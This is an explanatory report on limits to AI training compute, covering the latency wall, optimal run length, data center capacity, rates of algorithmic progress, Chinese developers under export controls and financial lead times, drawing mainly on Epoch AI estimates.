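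Communication delays eventually limit how large a training run can get, even with more chips. In each training step, a batch passes forward through the layers and backpropagation runs back through them. The next step can't begin until both passes finish.

In a model with 120 layers, each with two matrix multiplications, a forward and backward pass takes 4 × 120 = 480 multiplications, one after another. The chips that share a multiplication have to exchange results before the next one starts, and Epoch AI assumes this takes at least 9 microseconds. A training step therefore lasts at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips take part.

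Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can process 7.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, which suits a model of 360 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>. In general, the largest model that can finish in time has

*N* = (*T* × *B*) ÷ (80 × *L* × *t*)

parameters, where *T* is the length of the run, *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, *L* is the number of layers and *t* is the delay after each multiplication. Since compute grows with the square of *N*, halving the delay or doubling the batch would allow a run four times as large.

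Larger batches help only up to a point, called the critical batch size. The examples in a batch give an estimate of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more examples makes the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of steps, so most of the extra computing is wasted.

The critical batch size seems to rise as models improve, but nobody has published good measurements for the largest ones. Epoch AI's main calculation lets the batch grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. One 2024 study, by Zhang and colleagues, found faster growth:

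*B* = 17.75 × *D*<sup>0.47</sup>

For a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations on 820 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 180 million tokens. If the formula holds that far beyond the models the researchers tested, training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations instead of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>.

More network bandwidth, meaning more data per second, would raise the efficiency limit but not the latency wall. Lower latency would raise both, but it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of AI hardware. Developers could also shorten the run by using fewer layers, though little research shows how much performance would suffer. Training on fewer tokens would shorten it too, but would produce a worse model for the same compute.

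The 2024 forecast puts the latency limit at 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. It assumes larger batches and longer runs, which raise the limit, and deeper models and slower communication, which partly offset that increase. Both calculations put the limit at least ten times above the training run forecast for 2030, so latency matters more for the decade after.

### How long can a run last?

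The largest language-model training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs let developers increase training compute without buying more chips. But a developer that starts a run early has to use older chips and methods than one that starts later.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a fixed date. Methods improve threefold each year and chips give 1.35 times more performance per dollar, so waiting a year makes each day of training 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive. If the run lasts *d* years, the effective compute by the release date is proportional to

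*d* ÷ 4.05<sup>*d*</sup>

This is largest when *d* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. A one-year run achieves 94 percent of the maximum, and a two-year run 46 percent.

If training runs keep lengthening on trend, the largest will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead allows runs of up to a year and estimates that they will reach that length around 2029. Slower progress in methods would justify longer runs, since a developer would lose less by starting early. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens part of the argument for waiting to start.

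Once training runs stop getting longer, growth has to come from more or better chips. Training compute has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4 per year. Without that contribution, compute would grow about 3.6 times per year, unless developers expand their clusters faster to compensate. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs, but these yearly rates imply only about a fifth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.4 ÷ log 5).

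### Checking the forecast against 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outside researchers have to estimate it from hardware, training time or benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Precision of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
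| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | High |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | High |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative |

Grok 4 followed in July 2025, trained with about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in mid-2024 would have given 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> by then, so the largest run was 2.5 times the size forecast.

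The evidence for 2026 is much thinner. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, while the forecast's trend had reached 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the middle of the year. This doesn't show that growth stopped, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute, and no research institute appears to have published an estimate for any of them.

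The size of the largest data centers is a more indirect check. The table shows how much computation each record-size site could perform in 180 days at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision if it did nothing else. The last column extrapolates fourfold yearly growth from mid-2024.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Possible 180-day run | Forecast's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
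| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| January 2028 (expected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The last two capacities come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. By November 2026 one site could have produced a model with nearly 20 times Grok 4's compute. But developers share these sites and also use them to serve customers. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, for example.

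The record's seven-month doubling time means growth of 3.3 times per year. That is slower than the forecast's fourfold growth, so the margin in the table shrinks from about ten times to less than four. The rate is also uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times per year.

If the computing capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months after Hyperion, it would reach 32 million H100-equivalents in late 2029. Even with chips improving at their past rate, the site would need about 18 GW, or 9 GW if 8-bit training halved the number of chips. Both figures are well above the 5 GW that Epoch AI thought plausible for one campus, so a run of this size would probably have to span several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across more than one data center, but developers have not yet shown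 that they can link distant campuses for a run of record size.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. With Grok 4 as the starting point, that is 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, two and a half times the earlier forecast. Epoch AI saw no compelling reason for the trend to end before 2030, as long as investment kept growing. It was also less worried about data, because developers now use large amounts of compute to generate material for training models to reason. Separate groups of chips can generate different answers at the same time, so the latency wall limits this part of training less.

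Whether 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> is realistic depends heavily on how fast the world's total capacity grows. The table starts from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, which need about 30 GW at full load, and assumes that energy efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.28 per year. Both runs last 180 days at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision.

| Yearly growth in world capacity | Power needed at the end of 2029 | Share of capacity for 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | Share of capacity for 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
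|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 440 GW | 4% | 10% |
| 2 times | 180 GW | 10% | 25% |
| 1.6 times | 73 GW | 24% | 61% |

In the top row, growth continues at its present rate, which would require nearly as much power as the 477 GW the United States generated on average in 2023. In the bottom row, power for AI grows only about two and a half times in four years, and the smaller run uses a quarter of the world's AI capacity. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would reduce that share to 12 percent.

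Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for all its work. A single large run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity that year. So a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations still looks feasible in 2030 even if capacity growth slows considerably, provided a developer is willing to concentrate its chips on one model. A run of 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> would need much faster growth in power or a much larger share of the world's chips.

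Developers may also have better uses for the hardware. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to an expensive run. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

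## Can better software make up for missing hardware?

Software's ability to replace hardware depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. To measure that rate, researchers choose a test score and find how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. If one model needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a model released two years later needed 10<sup>23</sup>, methods improved tenfold, or about 3.2-fold per year. The gain includes improvements in training data as well as algorithms.

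Estimates of software progress depend on the target score researchers choose. Hernandez and Brown, whose study Cotra relied on, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easier target makes improvements look smaller, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute. A very hard target can make them look almost unlimited, because early methods might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

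Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting one equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next word of a text:

loss = *A* ÷ (*N* × e<sup>*aY*</sup>)<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* ÷ (*D* × e<sup>*bY*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *Y* is the number of years since a starting date. Better methods have the same effect as increasing the model's size at rate *a* and the amount of data at rate *b*. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the gain from methods grows at the rate *a* + *b*. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, so it falls by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8, each year. Most people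 round this to three.

### What remains if hardware stops growing

If methods improve threefold each year and the physical compute in the largest training run grows fourfold, effective compute grows 3 × 4 = 12 times. If physical compute stops growing, effective compute still grows threefold. This doesn't cut progress to a quarter, because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute. The new speed is

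ln 3 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.44

or 44 percent of the old one. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 6.3 years instead of 2.8.

A developer whose budget stops growing is better off than one whose hardware stops growing, because chips improve and the same budget buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and progress would continue at 60 percent of its old speed.

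Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the same thing from benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. On this scale, they assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average was 0.168. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and about 0.3 of that came from better methods. So with training compute fixed, progress would continue at a little over half its speed. In terms of compute, the gain from methods is

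e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

times a year. But the uncertainty is very large. The three Llama generations give central estimates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

### Catching up and going first

Much higher estimates come from measuring how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took several levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and the weighted average was 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

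The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest covers only seven months. A critic suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high numbers. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, so the critic withdrew the objection. A remaining objection is that later models may have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and that many use extra compute when answering, which isn't counted in their training compute. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

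Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer trying to be the first to reach a new level has no better model to learn from.

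Suppose the first company to reach a capability needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, a competitor could match it a year later with about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. But if the next capability requires 10<sup>27</sup> operations with today's methods, the first company to reach it next year will still need about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> if frontier progress is threefold a year, or 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it is sixfold. Someone who applied the catch-up rate to the frontier would badly underestimate how much hardware the next capability needs.

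The difference between three and six has other causes. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and mostly older models. The 2025 estimate uses benchmarks that also reflect some of the later training. Both rely on strong assumptions. The 2024 equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two more figures near three: a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about three from the prices of open models. The price-based estimate is weaker support than it looks, because prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it.

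Epoch AI's best guess, including all stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take at different rates.

| Yearly gain from methods | Physical compute grows fourfold a year | Physical compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.8 years | 6.3 years |
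| 6 times | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |

The rate at which methods improve matters much more when hardware stops growing. But the table assumes that this rate would stay the same without more hardware, which may be wrong.

### Gains that need large machines

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain over about a decade that the 2024 study had estimated. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining gains measured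 in isolation overstates progress.

The gain from the LSTM to the transformer grew with scale. At an easy target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a harder one 29 times less. Its loss falls faster as compute increases, so the two designs move further apart. At 2023 budgets of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, extrapolation gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is the gain from an early kind of transformer, 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data, and 2.6 covers everything else. The first two depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total is 2.1 times a year.

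This changes what the threefold rate means. At 2017 budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to match a transformer, and by 2023 it needed at least 352 times as much. Developers got that increase by buying more compute, without discovering anything new, and would not have got it if budgets had stayed at their 2017 level. A study of progress over time would still count it as an improvement in methods.

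Suppose half of the threefold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from using existing methods on larger machines. If hardware growth stops, the yearly gain falls to a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 12.6 years, twice as long as the table implies. The fraction is invented, but any such dependence makes a hardware shortage more harmful than multiplying separate hardware and software gains would suggest. A large company whose budget stops growing would still be better off than a small one, because it could try new designs at its existing scale.

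The extrapolation is the weakest part of the evidence. The LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 figure is about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, while few people have tried to optimize large LSTMs. With better tuning, the LSTM might have fallen behind more slowly.

### Could researchers have found the same methods with little compute?

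Researchers may be able to discover a method without the large machine needed to make it useful. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a review that sorted language-model improvements since about 2017 by whether they help small models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, helps at every size. In tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that help at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, compared with 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale.

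Josephson concludes that the most valuable advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But the tests used only one model size, and nearly all the advances that needed scale were the transformer and its derivatives. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT also weaken the conclusion, because they showed the transformer pulling ahead in runs of no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which take a single H100 around 42 minutes at 40 percent utilization. Comparing several small model sizes can sometimes reveal an advantage that will matter much more later.

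But they knew which design to test. A laboratory with hundreds of candidates also has to reject the ones that stop working at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have failed, and researchers would have learned little from that about GPT-4.

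Tom Davidson objects that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects worldwide train models near the largest size. He thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both could be right if researchers can make discoveries without record-size runs but still need far more compute than a university has. That leaves open whether AI systems doing the research could manage with less.

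Gains from better training data may depend less on scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, although new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training models with different combinations of designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That is only a third of 12 × 3.7, so the two improvements overlap.

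A team with little hardware can filter a dataset, train small models on it and see whether they improve. But Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Filtering also can't keep yielding gains forever, because most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. The yearly gain of 1.57 is well below three, possibly because some improvements don't show up at such a small scale.

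The strongest counter-evidence comes from two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to a software gain of two to five times a year. However, OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, in which case part of the gain came from the hardware used to train that model, which the comparison leaves out.

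### Reasoning in place of a larger model

A developer can also get better results from the same model by letting it compute more before it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches. Developers train it to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the behavior that led to success.

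Used together, the two methods can replace a large amount of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that they achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, although the saving varies by benchmark. In its example, a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the later stages could cut pretraining to $20 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

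Longer reasoning offsets some of the saving by making each answer cost more. If it adds one cent per answer, the $180 million is used up after 18 billion answers, or 18 answers each for a billion users. The smaller model partly makes up for this. Under the 20-token rule, a tenth of the pretraining compute means about a third of the parameters, so the model can write roughly three times as much text with the same compute. Whether using less pretraining and more reasoning helps a company with too few chips therefore depends on how many people use the model and how long it reasons.

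Reinforcement learning works better for some tasks than for others. It needs problems with answers that a program or a person can judge, and these take time to build. The quality of a five-year business plan, for example, is harder to score than a mathematics problem with a known solution.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer replacing scale with better training. Each major GPT model before it had used about 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to continue the pattern. Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

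Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did this because reinforcement learning offered a better return than more pretraining, and because competition left little time. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, more data and several more months. So OpenAI applied them as far as it could to a smaller model.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so it was not working with less hardware overall. The final training run shrank, but the experiments behind it probably grew. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a developer can reach a new level of capability without a larger training run, though it does little to show that OpenAI could have done so with fewer chips.

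Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 study by Denain and Barry in which three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Capabilities therefore improved faster while training compute for the best models grew slowly, but the same caution applies to this wider trend because the industry's total compute was growing quickly throughout.

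Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last, because reinforcement learning had started from a small base. Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as everything after it, so a company could increase the later stages tenfold with little effect on the total. By one estimate, the compute used for this later training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining after eight months, and another tenfold increase from there would make the whole run take more than five times as much compute.

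Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a lack of good data or training problems got in the way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but there is no public figure for its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

### Chinese developers under export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If Chinese companies have kept up anyway, software may be able to make up for missing hardware. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the H100, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek saved compute partly by using lower-precision arithmetic and a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's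 parameters for each token.

The comparison makes DeepSeek's methods look somewhat better than they are, since some researchers regard the Llama model as inefficient for its time. It also leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at large scale, so a company with very few chips could not have benefited as much.

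The lag behind the leaders has been fairly short. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026. In October 2026 it reported a similar gap for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

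A steady lag doesn't show that hardware is unimportant. If catching up becomes 16 times cheaper each year, then after seven months it takes

16<sup>7/12</sup> ≈ 5

times less training compute. At 60 times a year the factor is about 11. A company that always has between a fifth and an eleventh of the leader's training compute would therefore stay about seven months behind. Better evidence for substitution would be a lag that stayed the same while the hardware gap widened, or a Chinese model that reached a new level first with much less compute.

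The controls are also an imperfect experiment because they never fixed the amount of compute that Chinese companies could use. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original rules while keeping the H100's peak speed. Companies can also buy smuggled chips or rent restricted ones in data centers abroad. Nobody knows exactly how much compute these routes provide, or therefore how large a hardware disadvantage the software had to overcome.

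Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, makes the result even harder to interpret. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation, though distillation probably doesn't fully explain how Chinese models catch up. To the extent that Chinese models do rely on it, they depend partly on hardware in American data centers. If a shortage affected every developer at once, none would have a better-equipped competitor to learn from, so progress could slow much more than the Chinese record suggests.

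## How much would slower growth in compute delay AI capabilities?

Estimating how many years a hardware shortage would delay AI capabilities requires a forecast of how much compute growth will slow and a rule for converting compute into capability. Both are uncertain, but researchers have published estimates of each.

### Longer lead times

Growth in compute may slow partly because larger projects take longer to build. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how lead times grow with a developer's total investment in compute.

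| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

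Investment rises ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the wait grows from almost nothing to four or five years, or about one extra year for every tenfold increase in investment.

Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one expansion at a time and check that the resulting products make money before paying for the next, because the sums are enormous and nobody knows what the chips will earn. Each round of investment would then have to wait for the previous one, so long lead times would slow growth. They would have little effect if investors ordered everything at once.

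OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars in late 2030. Edelman and Ho move the date to around 2035 because delays accumulate with each round of growth, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away. The table approximates their calculation by assuming that each round multiplies the total by 2.2 and takes a year plus the lead time added by growth since 2025.

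| Round | Stock at the start | Added lead time | Length of round | End of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 billion | None | 1.0 years | Mid-2026 |
| 2 | $33 billion | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | Late 2027 |
| 3 | $73 billion | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | Mid-2029 |
| 4 | $160 billion | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | Mid-2031 |
| 5 | $351 billion | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | Late 2033 |

The stock is then $773 billion, and it passes a trillion about a year later.

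Edelman and Ho give inconsistent figures for the added wait. They mostly use one year per tenfold increase, but in their caveats they give eight months and say four months is plausible. The same calculation gives 2033 with eight months and 2032 with four. So the delay to a trillion-dollar stock could range from a little over one year to four or five years.

Their argument is also about a company's whole stock of compute, including the chips that serve customers. They thought a developer could still increase its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work.

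Investors have so far been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. Broadcom and Google, which profit when more of Google's chips are in use, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Five data centers are being built at the same time, so their lead times overlap.

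This is only partial evidence against the stepwise argument, because the lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and $50 billion is far less than $1 trillion.

Anthropic also waits less than the table implies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, it books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, even though it now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. It can book this late because it rents from companies that started building before it signed. Those companies still face the longer wait and the risk that nobody will want the capacity.

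When customer demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a significantly higher price than under its long-term contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A single developer can therefore pay more to avoid a long lead time, provided someone else has chips to rent.

### When spending stops growing

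In *Slowdown After 2028*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov (2025) predicts that a lack of money will cause a sharper slowdown. The chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 could together do 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and those planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026 could do about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is roughly 3.55-fold growth a year. Most of that growth came from spending, since the cost of a leading training system rose about 2.35-fold a year while computing power per dollar rose only 1.4-fold.

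If spending kept rising at that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody would pay for the second unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, growth would fall to the 1.4-fold a year that comes from better chips. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and doing so again would take

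ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

Nesov also expects the extra compute to help less, because developers will run out of text. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute but needs more data, up to six times as many tokens for each parameter in use. Training such a model with 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations would take about 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for the indexed web. Developers can repeat their data about five times with little loss, but the benefit shrinks after that.

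One reader replied that chip production would keep growing even if investment slowed. If production grew 1.3-fold a year and chips improved 1.2-fold a year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Chipmakers could also lower their prices, but according to a calculation in another reply, removing their profit margins entirely would save less than three years.

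Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually than growth in the largest new system. Suppose the world's capacity has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, and yearly spending then stays flat while chips improve 1.4-fold a year. If no chips are retired, capacity would still grow 1.86-fold in the first year, 1.65-fold in the second and 1.55-fold in the third. Experiments could therefore continue to expand for several years after the largest training systems had nearly stopped growing.

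Nesov's condition about commercial success now matters more than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, a rate that still compounds to more than fourfold a year.

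Even so, a $770 billion system in 2030 looks unaffordable for one company. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* puts OpenAI's revenue forecast for that year at $350 billion, less than half the cost. Higher revenue could postpone the slowdown, but spending can't continue to more than double every year unless revenue does too.

Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because he thinks each increase in compute will achieve less. He thought reinforcement learning had room for about a tenfold increase before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He guesses that further scaling will matter about half as much as it used to. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, so that year's results can't yet test his forecast.

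### Have the leading developers slowed down?

Spending figures from late 2026 show no slowdown yet. In November, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while Edelman and Ho started from 2.2-fold growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than the $8.9 billion that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives for the first half of the year.

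These figures overstate the growth in computing power to the extent that prices rose. They are also an early test, because companies ordered much of the capacity they used in 2026 before the year began. Anthropic's contracts give some indication of 2027. Of the $895 billion it has committed to spend, about $70 billion is due within 12 months, nearly three times its average rate of spending in the first nine months of 2026. The other $825 billion is a poor guide to near-term growth, because some of the commitments run until 2045.

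Developers also had room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, video generation and social media recommendation systems used much of the rest. Some compute also moves between AI developers. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, so it gained compute without waiting for a new data center to be built.

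How long this can continue depends on the difference between the growth rates:

share after *t* years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)<sup>*t*</sup>

In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leaders start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grow fourfold a year while the world's capacity grows threefold, which would give them about 80 percent after five years. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the more recent figure, they would reach 80 percent in just over three years, or early 2029.

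The limit comes sooner if their competitors grow as fast. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest AI developers total 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation. If all five grew fourfold a year, they would need the entire world supply by early 2028. They would have to slow down before then, because other users would pay to keep some chips.

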